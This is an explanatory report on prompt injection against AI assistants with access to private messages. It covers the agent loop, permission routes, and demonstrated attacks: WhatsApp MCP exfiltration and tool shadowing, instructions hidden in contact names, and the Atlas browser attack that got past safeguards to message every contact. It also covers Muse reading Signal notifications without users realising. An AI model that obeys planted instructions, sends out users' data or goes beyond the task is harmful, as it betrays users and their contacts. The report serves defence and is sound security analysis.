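# Prompt injection through AI assistants that can read and send private messages

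## What is prompt injection, and why do private messages matter to it?

Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction even though the person it works for did not give it. The problem is most serious for assistants (developers also call them agents), which are language models connected to tools that let them read a user's data and act for the user. An assistant connected to a messaging app takes in text from anyone who can message its user. If it can also send messages, it can act on that text in the user's name. Consumers now have such assistants. In August 2026, OpenAI released a ChatGPT plugin for Apple's Messages app. Sataua (2026) reported in *Fortune* that it lets ChatGPT search old texts, summarise group chats, draft replies and send messages from a Mac.

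### How an assistant works

An assistant runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and an assistant that handles messages works the same way.

When a user types "catch me up on my messages", a program assembles a prompt from the standing instructions of the assistant's maker, a list of available tools with descriptions, and the user's request. Software converts the prompt into tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a language model processes, and the model generates more tokens in response. These form either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to a program, in this case to fetch the unread messages. The program carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces an answer, which can take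 many rounds.

After the first round, the prompt contains the maker's instructions, the user's request and, say, fourteen messages from a sister, a colleague, a courier firm and an unknown number. The model generates its next step from all of this text. If the message from the unknown number contains a request to forward the user's recent chats, that request is in the same sequence of tokens as the user's own, and the next tool call may carry it out. In Bolin's example, a tool call consists of the tool's name, its arguments and an identifying number. It doesn't record which sentence of the prompt led to it, so the program that sends the message cannot distinguish a call the user caused from one the stranger caused.

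Planted text also stays in the conversation. The program resubmits the earlier messages and tool results with each new request, so a sentence that had no effect the first time could still have one when the user asks for something else.

### Why instructions and data run together

Each item in Bolin's initial prompt is labelled with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have, and tool results enter as a separate type of item. Developers also train models to respect such differences. *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes OpenAI's research towards models that distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions. But these labels only make some outputs more likely than others, so low-priority text can still influence the result.

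An older flaw, SQL injection, has a fix that fully separates commands from data. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, so a visitor who types SQL where the site expected a name can get the database to run it. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query. The program gives the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for the gap. The database never interprets that value as part of the command, whatever it contains.

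A prompt has no such gap. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, technical director David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". He thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be completely cured. He says detectors, special training and markers around untrusted text all help, but each tries to impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

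A partial defence is much less useful in security than elsewhere, because the attacker can try again. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls catching 95% of attacks a failing grade. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent twenty messages would have a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since twenty copies of one failed wording will mostly fail together. But the attacker can reword them, and David C notes that the possible rewordings are endless. Retrying is risky for the attacker because failed attempts leave traces, so David C recommends that developers log what the model takes in and which tools it calls.

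People who work on prompt injection disagree about what kind of problem it is. OpenAI classes it as social engineering, like the phishing emails that trick people. On that view, a model might in time become as hard to fool as a wary colleague. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, set that goal in an October 2025 post, though he also called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" (reproduced at length in Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*). David C prefers the older idea of a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges manages to misdirect. An assistant fits this description because it can open a user's chats when a stranger can't. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks language models are "inherently confusable". He therefore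 thinks designers should assume the deception will sometimes work and limit what the assistant can do when it does. For private messages, his view seems the safer starting point, because nobody can undo the leak once the assistant has forwarded a conversation to a stranger.

### Direct and indirect injection

The stranger in the example never uses the assistant, whereas in direct prompt injection the attacker types the text in personally, as a visitor to a shop's chatbot might do to override the shop's instructions. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" and modelled it on SQL injection, wants to reserve the term for cases where trusted and untrusted text mix. He uses "jailbreaking" for attempts to trick a model directly into producing embarrassing output. He insists on the distinction because developers who confuse the two tend to conclude that only the model's vendor has anything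 to lose.

Indirect prompt injection is prompt injection placed in content that the assistant reads during a task, such as a message, an email, a web page or a contact name. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing chat and on test applications they had built with the GPT-4 model. They wrote that researchers had until then assumed the attacker was the person typing.

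They also distinguished two ways of delivering the text. An attacker can plant it on a web page and wait for an assistant to retrieve it, or send it directly to a chosen victim, for example by emailing someone whose assistant processes the inbox. Private messages work like the email, since the attacker picks the target and doesn't have to rely on search rankings. The researchers outlined the attack that now concerns makers of messaging assistants, in which an assistant reads an email containing instructions, looks up personal data and sends it off, with no human involved at any step.

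### Three capabilities in one app

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for when indirect injection can cost a user private data. An assistant is exposed if it combines:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

Security people call that last step exfiltration, which means moving private data to where an attacker can read it. By June 2025, Willison had listed three cases of data theft by this route from the preceding few weeks and fourteen earlier ones, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browser assistant Operator in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Those fixes stopped the model from sending private data to the attacker but left it vulnerable to injected instructions.

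The three capabilities often come from different tools, and the user creates the danger by connecting them. A messaging app with read and send access supplies all three on its own. One example is a WhatsApp connector built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data. Its tools include ones that search contacts, list messages and send messages (Willison, 2025, *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*). The listing tool returns private data and untrusted content together, because the sister's message and the stranger's message appear in the same output. The sending tool can then pass the private data to an attacker. Willison pointed out that an ordinary incoming WhatsApp message might be enough for an attack, without any malicious software being installed. He raised this as a question about the design and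 did not report testing it.

The usual fix is to block the route by which data leaves, but here that route is the messaging feature the user wanted. A read-only connection reduces the risk but does not remove it if the assistant has other tools, because data can also leave through a request to a website, an image that loads from an outside server, or a link that the user clicks.

Theft is not the only harm. Greshake and colleagues noted that injected text can make a model give a false summary of someone else's email, which requires no sending tool. They also described injected text that spreads like a computer worm, when an assistant reads it in one email and sends it on in another. In private messages, the injected text would reach the next victim from a friend's account.

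### What the attacker needs

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. Here the attacker can only get text into a conversation that the assistant will read. To do that, the attacker only needs to have the victim's phone number, belong to a group that the victim is also in, or be one of the victim's contacts. The attacker has no access to the victim's phone or computer, does not know the victim's passwords and has installed nothing.

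The user doesn't have to be careless for the attack to work. People install these assistants to handle requests like "Catch me up on my messages." Or Yair, a researcher at the security firm SafeBreach, found a flaw in Google's Gemini on Android that required the victim to ask for pending notifications and then answer a harmless-looking question. Google fixed it in November 2025, according to TechRadar's *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an assistant to respond to the night's emails, and one of them misleads the model into finding the user's bank statements and sharing them with the attacker. OpenAI advises giving narrow instructions, because a broad one, such as to review the inbox and take whatever action is needed, leaves more room for hidden text to redirect the work. Narrow instructions make the attack harder but don't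 rule it out, and they make the assistant less convenient.

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote about prompt injection that it had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers", though it expected them to spend considerable time and money on it.

### Why encryption does not help

Many people's messages are end-to-end encrypted. As *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) explains, the sender's device scrambles the message, the messaging company passes on the scrambled version, and the recipient's device restores the original with a secret key that only the recipient's side holds. Nobody in between can learn even whether the message contains a particular word.

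Encryption stops protecting a message on the recipient's device, which has to produce readable text to display it. Knodel and colleagues observe that no technical measure could let people read their own messages but prevent them from showing them to others, just as no secret code stops a friend from passing round a letter after decoding it. They add that the comparison understates the problem, since the friend has to decide to share the letter, whereas a service provider can set up a device to hand over readable copies automatically. An assistant with access to messages gets them on the device, once they are readable. When Reuters and the makers of the encrypted messenger Signal tested Meta's assistant Muse in 2026, it obtained Signal messages through permissions on the device. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* made clear that the findings gave no indication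 that Signal's encryption had been broken.

Another reason encryption does not prevent prompt injection is that the attacker is a legitimate sender. The app encrypts the attacker's message like any other, delivers it unaltered and decrypts it for the recipient. Encryption also removes one possible defence, because a company that cannot read messages in transit cannot scan them for planted instructions. Running the model on the user's own device, which Knodel and colleagues recommend where possible, keeps the conversation off the assistant maker's servers. It does not protect the user from injection, because a local model with the same tools still processes the attacker's message.

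### Passcodes, and three questions

A one-time passcode (OTP) is a short code that works once and expires quickly. A service sends it by text message or email to check that the person signing in controls that number or address. Inboxes hold many of these codes because banks, shops and other services send a new one for each sign-in they want to check, and the messages remain after the codes expire. In the forum post *Misleading iOS prompt claims developers "will receive" user data*, a developer quotes Apple's warning to iPhone users who turn on a text-filtering app, which says their messages may include "bank verification codes". An assistant that can read and forward messages may therefore have access to what is needed to enter the user's other accounts, as well as to the user's conversations.

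The rest of this report covers three questions. The first is whose text reaches the model, and under what conditions the model acts on it. The second is which messages, codes and other data can leave, and by what route. The third is whether an assistant's request for approval to send something shows the user what it is about to send, and to whom.

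## How do AI assistants get access to messages, and who agrees to it?

An assistant can reach a person's messages by at least six routes, and most use permissions that are older than AI assistants. Backup programs need Full Disk Access, a macOS setting that lets a program read nearly all of the user's files. Screen readers and similar aids for disabled people need the accessibility permission, which lets a program read the screen and operate other apps. Smartwatch apps on Android need notification access, which lets one app read the notifications of the others. None of these permissions can be limited to a single conversation, so a user who wants help with one chat usually has to expose all their chats.

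| Route | What opens it | What the assistant can reach | Can it send? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated plugin (ChatGPT on a Mac) | Full Disk Access, Contacts, Automation, Accessibility | All stored chats, and most of the disk | Yes |
| MCP server for iMessage | Full Disk Access for the program that starts it | All stored chats, and most of the disk | Yes, if it has a sending tool |
| Notification access | One Android permission | New messages from any app whose notifications show text | Sometimes, through a notification's reply button |
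| Screen reading and control | Screen Recording and Accessibility | Anything an app can display | Yes, by clicking and typing |
| Logged-in web session | A browser extension | Anything the signed-in site shows | Yes, with the site's own controls |
| Self-hosted agent | Whatever its owner grants | For iMessage, direct and group chats, and most of the disk | Yes |

The table shows what the permissions allow. Assistant makers often set narrower limits in their own software, but the user then depends on that software working as its maker describes.

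### OpenAI's Apple Messages plugin

OpenAI released its ChatGPT plugin for Apple's Messages app on 20 August 2026. It covers iMessage (Apple's encrypted service), SMS, and RCS, the successor to SMS. iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's release notes and plugin guide, reports that it works in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, but not in ordinary ChatGPT chats. People can't use it to text ChatGPT from another device. It comes with every ChatGPT plan but runs only on Macs with Apple processors. Workplace administrators can turn it off, according to iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT can now read and send your Apple Messages on Mac*.

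MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026) lists uses that OpenAI suggests, including checking the user's calendar to offer a friend some free evenings, collecting birthdays from chats, and finding spam to delete. Checking the calendar gives the model a second source of private data besides the messages, and looking for spam means reading messages from strangers.

Engadget's *ChatGPT on Mac can now read and respond to Apple iMessages*, citing Bloomberg's reporting, describes how to set up the plugin. The user approves access to the message history, turns on Full Disk Access in the Mac's settings, and lets ChatGPT see contact names and use automation tools. Automation here means AppleScript, a language that lets one Mac program give commands to another. Sataua also lists the Accessibility permission.

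Messages keeps its conversations in a database on the Mac's disk, and any application with the right permissions can read it, as The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* points out. OpenAI therefore didn't need Apple's cooperation. It told Sataua that the plugin uses existing macOS capabilities rather than a new interface that Apple built for ChatGPT. The plugin sends texts by operating the Messages app, so they come from the user's own account. By default the user has to approve each text, and a later section examines this approval step.

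Full Disk Access covers Apple's Mail, Safari's browsing history and local backups as well as Messages, according to Proton, a privacy company that sells a rival AI assistant and so has a commercial reason to stress this. macOS does not confine the plugin to the Messages database, so the user has to trust OpenAI to do that. Proton does not claim that ChatGPT reads everything on the computer, but it warns that a later update could start using the wider access without triggering a new permission request. The breadth of the permission matters for prompt injection even if OpenAI never changes the plugin. If a planted instruction misdirects the assistant, only limits inside OpenAI's own software can prevent it from accessing the other files.

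### What leaves the Mac

OpenAI says the plugin runs locally by default, doesn't index the user's messages and reads them only when a request calls for it. If the user asks for a summary of the chat with one contact, ChatGPT reads that thread. Sataua reports that the app then keeps its own record of the exchange on the Mac unless the user chooses cloud storage. With cloud storage, the message text in that record can stay on OpenAI's servers until the user deletes it, and may also inform ChatGPT's Memories, the details it retains about a user between conversations.

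These statements cover only where the search happens and where the record stays. A model has to receive text to summarise it, and ChatGPT's models normally run on OpenAI's servers, so the relevant messages presumably leave the Mac at least while they are processed. The Next Web noted that OpenAI's release notes did not specify which parts of a conversation are sent for processing. It is therefore unclear whether a search sends only the matching messages or also the ones around them, and how long the servers keep text that the user has not chosen to store.

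Proton argues that messages become subject to the same terms as any other ChatGPT conversation. Under those terms, OpenAI trains its models on conversations from Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts unless users turn this off. It does not train on conversations from business and education accounts by default. Proton bases its argument on OpenAI's general privacy policy, and it is unclear how this fits with OpenAI's assurance that message content stays on the Mac.

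Exposing messages between a lawyer and client to a third party can affect whether they stay legally confidential. Holland & Hart's *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?*, a note from a US law firm, calls local processing "reassuring but not dispositive". It describes this area of law as unsettled and says it would also matter whether the processing exposed content beyond the client's device and whether the client had behaved like someone who expected confidentiality.

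### MCP servers and self-hosted agents

Programmers had connected assistants to Messages before OpenAI did. Solanasis' *Claude + Apple iMessage on macOS for CRM Note Entry*, a technical note from March 2026, found several active projects with similar methods. They read the Messages database with Full Disk Access and sent texts through AppleScript.

Some of these projects are MCP servers. docs.rs' *dkdc-io-imessage*, the documentation for one such server, instructs the user to grant Full Disk Access to whatever program starts it, such as a terminal, Codex or Claude Code (Anthropic's coding assistant). That whole program then has the permission, not just the server. The server also has a list of contacts with whom the model may exchange messages, which is a much tighter limit than Full Disk Access, but the server's own code has to enforce it.

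Anthropic's plugin directory includes a similar plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's own *iMessage*, which has more than 15,000 installs. Unlike OpenAI's plugin, it lets people text the assistant. The user can limit it to messages from their own account, approve particular contacts, or let people in with a pairing code that expires after an hour. The user can also set Claude to respond in group chats only when someone addresses it.

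Users can change these settings only by typing a command on the computer, not by sending a message, and Anthropic presents this as preventing prompt injection. This stops strangers from adding themselves to the approved list by text, but a planted instruction can still reach the model if an approved contact sends or forwards text containing it. Anthropic also calls the bridge "fully local", which raises the same question as OpenAI's use of the word, since Claude's models normally run on remote servers too. Anthropic allows much less on the iPhone. Its documentation, as Solanasis quotes it, says Claude "does not read existing messages or emails, only creates new content".

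OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, can take the same route into iMessage. An unofficial setup guide at clawproviders.pages.dev tells the user to grant Full Disk Access to the terminal or to Node, a program that runs JavaScript code, and covers both direct and group chats. The owner of a self-hosted agent chooses the model, the permissions and any approval step, so safety depends heavily on how carefully the owner sets it up. Self-hosting doesn't necessarily keep the messages on the owner's computer. The setup in the guide connects OpenClaw to OpenAI's Codex with an OpenAI access key, so the text still goes to an outside company.

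OpenAI restricts the plugins that outside developers can publish in its directory. OpenAI's *Plugins* forbids them to collect or process passwords and one-time codes, or to serve mainly as unofficial connectors to someone else's service. A plugin that returned the contents of an ordinary inbox, including one-time codes, would probably break these rules. Developers must also label any message-sending tool as a write action so that ChatGPT can ask for confirmation. These requirements apply only to plugins published in the directory, so a user can still connect Codex to an unlisted server such as the one on docs.rs.

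### Screens, browsers and mail accounts

An assistant that can see and operate the screen can read and send messages without a messaging plugin. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a Computer Use plugin that can read a Mac's screen, click and type once the user has granted the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions. OpenAI's *Computer Use* suggests it for jobs such as reading from an app that has no plugin. The user chooses which apps ChatGPT may operate and can leave out a messenger. If the user includes one, the assistant sees only what the app is displaying, but this is a weak limit because the assistant can scroll back or open another chat.

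OpenAI also offers a way to share much less. When the user presses both Command keys, ChatGPT receives an "Appshot", a picture of the front window plus whatever text the app makes available. In OpenAI's example, the user shares a thread from the workplace messenger Slack and asks whether they need to respond. This option comes closest to exposing one chat at a time.

In a browser, an assistant gets access to messages through the user's own login. OpenAI's Chrome extension works in the user's regular browser, including on sites where the user is already signed in. If one of those sites is a webmail page or the web version of a messenger, the assistant can read whatever the user can read there and send messages from the user's account. The user can review the list of allowed websites and remove any of them.

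An assistant can also use a password to get into an email account. In late October 2026, OpenAI released an iCloud Mail plugin that can search, read and send email. MacStories reports that it needs an app-specific password, which the user creates for a single program. This exposes a great deal of mail, but it gives access only to the online account, not to files on the Mac. The user can cancel this password without changing the main one.

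### Reuters' tests of Meta's Muse

Notification access doesn't expose old conversations, but it does expose new messages from every app that shows their text in notifications, as encrypted messengers often do. Google's Gemini can read notifications on Android, which is how the SafeBreach attack described earlier reached it. Meta's assistant Muse uses the same permission and has had more than 10 million downloads since its launch in September 2026. Some Meta employees did not realise that Muse had this access.

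The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*, a Reuters report of 18 November 2026, describes an employee whose Muse reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal. She wrote in an internal post that she had not given it access to other apps and did not recall it asking. A colleague replied that Muse had notification access by default on Android phones. Reuters described her post to staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, and worked with them to reproduce what she had seen.

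The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on different devices. Meta provides a "Connector" tool for linking Muse to other apps, but Muse bypassed it and used permissions from its initial setup. It took the message text from notifications on an Android phone, and used accessibility tools and screenshots on an Apple laptop. Shivam explains in *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy* that Muse navigated to Signal, captured the conversations on the screen and extracted their text. The same requests failed on an iPhone, and Apple has since moved to restrict the method used on the laptop.

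The testers asked for the messages, so the tests show that Muse could use its permissions this way, but not how often it does so unasked. The evidence for unasked use comes from employees' own accounts.

Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the cases Reuters had collected "isolated incidents" and said Muse can access other apps only with users' explicit permission. Employees had also complained of receiving what looked like other people's chats and bank balances. Roberts attributed many of those complaints to hallucination, where the model makes up details, and said Meta had already fixed the problem. Reuters could not establish whether the data was real. Meta later told Ars Technica that its employees use different versions of Muse from the public, according to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*.

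Neither hallucination nor a staff version explains the Signal tests, because people outside Meta watched Muse retrieve message text. Roberts's point about permissions does apply, since the testers had granted them during setup. But that point doesn't address what users think they are granting. Someone who lets an assistant see notifications so that it can mention a delivery has not clearly agreed to let it read Signal messages.

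### The other people in the conversation

Even if a user understands what access they are giving an AI assistant, the other people in their chats haven't agreed to it. OpenAI defends its Messages plugin by saying that it is off until the user installs it, requires several separate permissions and reads messages only on request. Engadget concluded that nobody would install it by accident. These measures do protect the installer, but the other people in the conversation see no permission screen and get no notice.

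Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert whom Sataua interviewed, calls the integration "one of the most dangerous things I have seen in technology" and compares granting the access to installing spyware. He accepts that the encryption remains intact, but objects that the plugin brings a third party into the conversation, able to read messages without the senders' knowledge. He distinguishes this from a screenshot, which he sees as a breach of one person's trust. He also worries that if copies end up on another company's servers, hackers, insiders or governments could look for them there, which he calls a "side door" around encryption. OpenAI's default of local storage reduces this risk, but not for users who choose cloud storage.

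Dave Richardson, chief technology officer of the mobile security company Lookout, thinks "spyware" is "a little too strong". He told Sataua that spyware typically takes information without the user's permission, while this feature requires permission. He still sees "significant risk", because people who give OpenAI or Anthropic access to their messages lose many of the benefits of end-to-end encryption. He also sees the plugin as part of a trend. Lookout, which sells protection against such risks, analysed more than 420 million Android and iOS apps and found that the permissions and capabilities of AI-related apps had grown over the past year.

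Richardson asks whether the owner of the device agreed to the plugin, and the owner did, while Walsh is thinking of everyone who writes to that owner. Richardson uses "spyware" in its ordinary sense, and calling the plugin spyware hides the fact that its user chose it. But his argument gives the people who write to that user no reason to feel better about the plugin.

People could already forward a text or paste it into ChatGPT, but a single request to the plugin can search years of conversations. The Next Web observes that when one member of a group chat turns on the plugin, they expose what everyone else has written.

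Freedom of the Press Foundation, which gives journalists security training, warns in its newsletter *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* that people don't always know whether someone they are talking to has given a company's chatbot access to the conversation. This matters a good deal to a journalist's source. Proton raises the same concern about messages to doctors and lawyers, and adds that US authorities could in some cases obtain copies from OpenAI without a warrant or notice to the user. It suggests asking contacts before letting ChatGPT process their messages. Holland & Hart advises lawyers to discuss with clients which devices and accounts third parties can read, and to keep highly sensitive matters out of text messages.

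A successful prompt injection can also harm the user's contacts. If a planted message makes the assistant forward a thread to a stranger, the stranger also sees what the contacts wrote, and they had no reason to hold anything back when they wrote it.

Computer History, a different OpenAI product, captures activity in chosen apps so that ChatGPT can recall it later. OpenAI advises users to pause it during sensitive communications "unless the people involved have agreed", but leaves it to users to ask them.

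At least one regulator has intervened on behalf of people whose data an AI agent collected without asking them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission got the social network X to stop training AI on such data collected by its agent Grok Bot, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal*. The data included material such as holiday photos that someone had sent to a friend with a connected agent. The Insider describes a change only to training, so the friend's agent could presumably still read the photos.

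## How does an incoming message make an assistant act?

A user of OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent, might make an ordinary request such as "Read my Telegram messages and send me action items." Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* gives this as an example of a risky request, because OpenClaw would treat a malicious link from an unknown sender like a message from family. Suppose a stranger has sent this user a message with an instruction to forward recent conversations to another number. Six things have to happen for the attack to succeed, and a defence at any of them could stop it.

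### From arrival to effect

When a message arrives, the messaging app stores it. An assistant that works only on request does nothing more until it is asked. But OpenClaw can also act as a chat partner, in which case an incoming message is enough to start the model. OpenClaw's documentation says that it screens senders of direct iMessages through "pairing" by default. The independent guide OpenClaw Playbook explains that an unknown sender receives a short code, and the agent does not process the message until the owner approves that sender.

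Like the approved list in Anthropic's iMessage plugin, pairing doesn't stop hostile text that comes from an approved friend's account. A security advisory published by the software company GitLab also describes a pairing defect in OpenClaw that could let someone approved for direct iMessages count as authorised in group chats too. Pairing doesn't help when an assistant searches an existing inbox, because the stranger's message is already in it.

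Next, the user asks the assistant for something. If the request is about one conversation and the program fetches only that conversation, the attack could end here. A request to catch up on everything brings in messages from every sender, including the stranger. The wording of the request matters less than what the tool returns, because a tool that can only list all recent chats will return the stranger's text even when the user asks about one conversation.

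The program then retrieves the messages and adds them to the prompt. It can mark them as untrusted, but developers sometimes forget a category. The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenClaw marked pages it fetched from the web but not the contacts and locations that people shared in chats. GitLab's advisory describes a worse error, in which OpenClaw stored messages passed from one session to another under the "user" role, with no record of where they came from. The second session's model therefore received the text in the same form as a request from the owner.

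At the fourth step, the model generates its response and may treat the stranger's sentence as part of its task. Training and detection software make this less likely but don't rule it out.

If the model follows the injected instruction, it produces a tool call, and ordinary code can intervene at that point without having to judge what the text means. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, examined OpenClaw in February 2026 and listed messages among the routes by which attackers can inject instructions. Among other remedies, it suggests restricting the tools an agent may call when it is working with untrusted data. In the Telegram example, the program could block messages to anyone except the user once the model had read a stranger's text. The user only wanted a list of action items, so the block would not interfere with their request.

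OpenClaw's experimental tool for WhatsApp voice calls is limited even more tightly, because it can only call the person who made the request. It has no field for a phone number, so planted text cannot redirect the call. A general messaging tool can't work this way, because the user has to be able to choose a recipient.

Finally, the program carries out the call and sends the message. A confirmation prompt before this step is the last chance to prevent that, and later sections examine how well it works. Once the message is sent, the user can only limit the damage. For example, a cap on the number of recipients could keep the assistant from messaging hundreds of people, though the first message would still go out.

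### The WhatsApp demonstrations

Invariant Labs, a company that researches and sells security tools for AI agents, carried out such an attack in April 2025. *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the company's test, which connected Cursor, a program for writing code with an AI assistant, to an MCP server that could read and send WhatsApp messages. The attacker needed only the victim's WhatsApp number.

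The researchers sent the user a message containing planted instructions, which appeared in the output when the assistant listed the user's chats. The instructions were to send the user's next outgoing message to a different number and include the phone numbers of the user's recent contacts, with a false technical reason for doing so. The assistant complied, and the contacts' numbers went to the attacker through WhatsApp's own sending tool. WhatsApp's encryption worked normally but offered no protection, since the attacker was the message's legitimate recipient.

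The attack did nothing conspicuous when the assistant read the message. When the user later asked the assistant to send something, the attack altered that request. The user therefore expected the assistant to send a WhatsApp message, and at first glance Cursor's approval dialog showed only a harmless greeting, a problem discussed in a later section.

In the other version of the attack, the user had also connected an MCP server that the attacker controlled, which offered a tool that returned a fact of the day. The assistant's program puts the tool descriptions from every connected server into the same prompt, and the malicious server's description contained instructions for using the WhatsApp server's sending tool. The model followed these instructions without calling the fact-of-the-day tool.

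Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published six days earlier, calls this technique shadowing and reports the same result with email. Cursor sent every email to the attacker even when the user had named another recipient. Isolating the malicious server from the rest of the computer would not have helped, because the attack worked through text that the assistant's program had fetched.

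The first time the server ran, it supplied an innocent description, which the user approved. The second time, it replaced this with the malicious one, and the assistant's program did not tell the user that the description had changed. Invariant Labs recommends that such programs store a digital fingerprint of each approved description and check the description against it before use. This would have caught the switch, but it does not protect against the version of the attack that arrives as a WhatsApp message.

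Invariant Labs says the second-server attack could take the user's entire chat history "when in context". It could take only text that the assistant had already retrieved, so the loss depended on how much the listing tool returned. The attack by message took only the contacts' phone numbers and was slightly harder to carry out. The researchers had to fit their text to the format in which the model received chats. They suggest that models may give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions, perhaps because of training, but they did not test this. They showed that both attacks could work but did not measure how often. Their account includes no response from Cursor or the developer of the WhatsApp server.

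A second server can also cause harm without deceiving a model. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a defect in a WhatsApp MCP server for Claude. The part of the program that held the WhatsApp connection accepted commands without a password from any other program running under the user's account. Another MCP server could use it to send messages, or to send out private files as WhatsApp attachments. A web page that the user visited could do the same in some circumstances. Training the model could not have prevented this, because the commands never passed through a model. This was an ordinary software bug, and version 0.2.1 fixed it by requiring a secret token with every command and confining attachments to one folder.

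### Instructions in a contact's name

Besides text, messages can contain contact cards and map locations, which an assistant's program has to turn into text before a language model can process them. Yohann Sillam of the security company Imperva examined how OpenClaw did this.

Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes an attacker who sends the victim a contact with an instruction hidden far along in the name field. The attacker also gives the victim a reason to pass the contact on to the assistant, such as a suggestion to look up the person's business. The messaging app shows only the start of the name, so the victim sees what looks like an ordinary name. OpenClaw passed the full name to the model, and nothing in its format reliably showed where the name ended and the owner's text resumed.

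In Imperva's test, OpenClaw followed a planted instruction to download and run a program from a server the researchers controlled. The program only created an empty file as proof, but an attacker could have run something harmful on the owner's computer with whatever access the agent had. The same method worked with a vCard, the standard file format for contact details, and with the label on a shared location.

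Imperva's researchers had first hidden the instruction in a picture, in a colour close to the background, and the model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preview, did not follow it. They think developers had trained it against this well-known trick but not against unusual carriers such as contact names. That is plausible, but how the instruction reached the model may also explain the result. The contact name arrived as plain text alongside the owner's request, whereas the other instruction was faint lettering in an image. The tests do not show which difference mattered. If Imperva is right, training against known attacks will leave gaps wherever an app lets people share a new kind of object.

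OpenClaw's developers responded before Imperva published its findings, releasing version 2026.4.23, which moved contact names, vCard fields and location labels out of the main prompt text and into a separate channel marked as untrusted. This repairs the retrieval step, but the model still receives the attacker's words and has to be trained to ignore them. Imperva says it found similar patterns in other assistants, which it does not name. It also notes that no standard governs how messaging objects are converted to text for a model, so each developer can make the same mistake.

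The Hacker News article on Imperva's work also covers an email attack on OpenClaw that the security company Varonis found. According to the article, no patch fixes the email attack, and the remedy is to limit what the agent can do on its own. Michael Freeman, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Armis, told Bloomberg that attackers had breached some of the firm's customers through OpenClaw, but he gave no details, so it is unclear whether prompt injection was involved. The Star reprinted the Bloomberg article as *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026).

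### From a web page to every WhatsApp contact

Planted text can reach a user's private messages without arriving as a message. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, demonstrated this on Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, and presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026.

Zenity's *Grand Theft Atlas* describes an attack that begins with a comment under a popular post on the social network X. A user asks Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread. The comment leads the agent to the attacker's website, where the signup process includes further tasks. Atlas followed these steps, opening WhatsApp Web, where the user was already logged in, reading the contact list, and sending a phishing message to every contact from the user's own account. Atlas had several safeguards, including filters for suspicious content and an instruction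 to ask before sending, but the researchers got past them by disguising the planted text and misleading the agent about its situation.

The user did nothing unusual, and the attacker did not have to know who the user was. Keeping the assistant away from strangers' messages would not have helped, because the instructions came from a public web page. The danger came from combining web browsing with a logged-in messaging account. Browsers normally keep the two apart through the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or acting on another. That policy only restricts websites, and a browser agent works across all the user's tabs with the user's own logins, so an instruction on one site can lead it to act on another.

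Zenity also got Atlas to fill an Amazon basket and change the delivery address, but OpenAI had blocked Atlas in code from pressing the final purchase button. Zenity's researchers tried for a couple of days to get round the block and failed. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. A limit set in code is much stronger than an instruction that the model may not follow, but it has to cover every route to the same result. Blocking one of a messaging assistant's sending tools would do little if the assistant could open the web version of the app and type there.

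OpenAI and Zenity disagree about whether the weakness has been fixed. Zenity reported the attacks on 11 January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the report on 17 February. Zenity says there is no patch because the weakness is inherent to browser agents, and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also described the findings as unpatched. But The Indian Express quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had released an update earlier in 2026 that addressed the problem and improved Atlas's protections.

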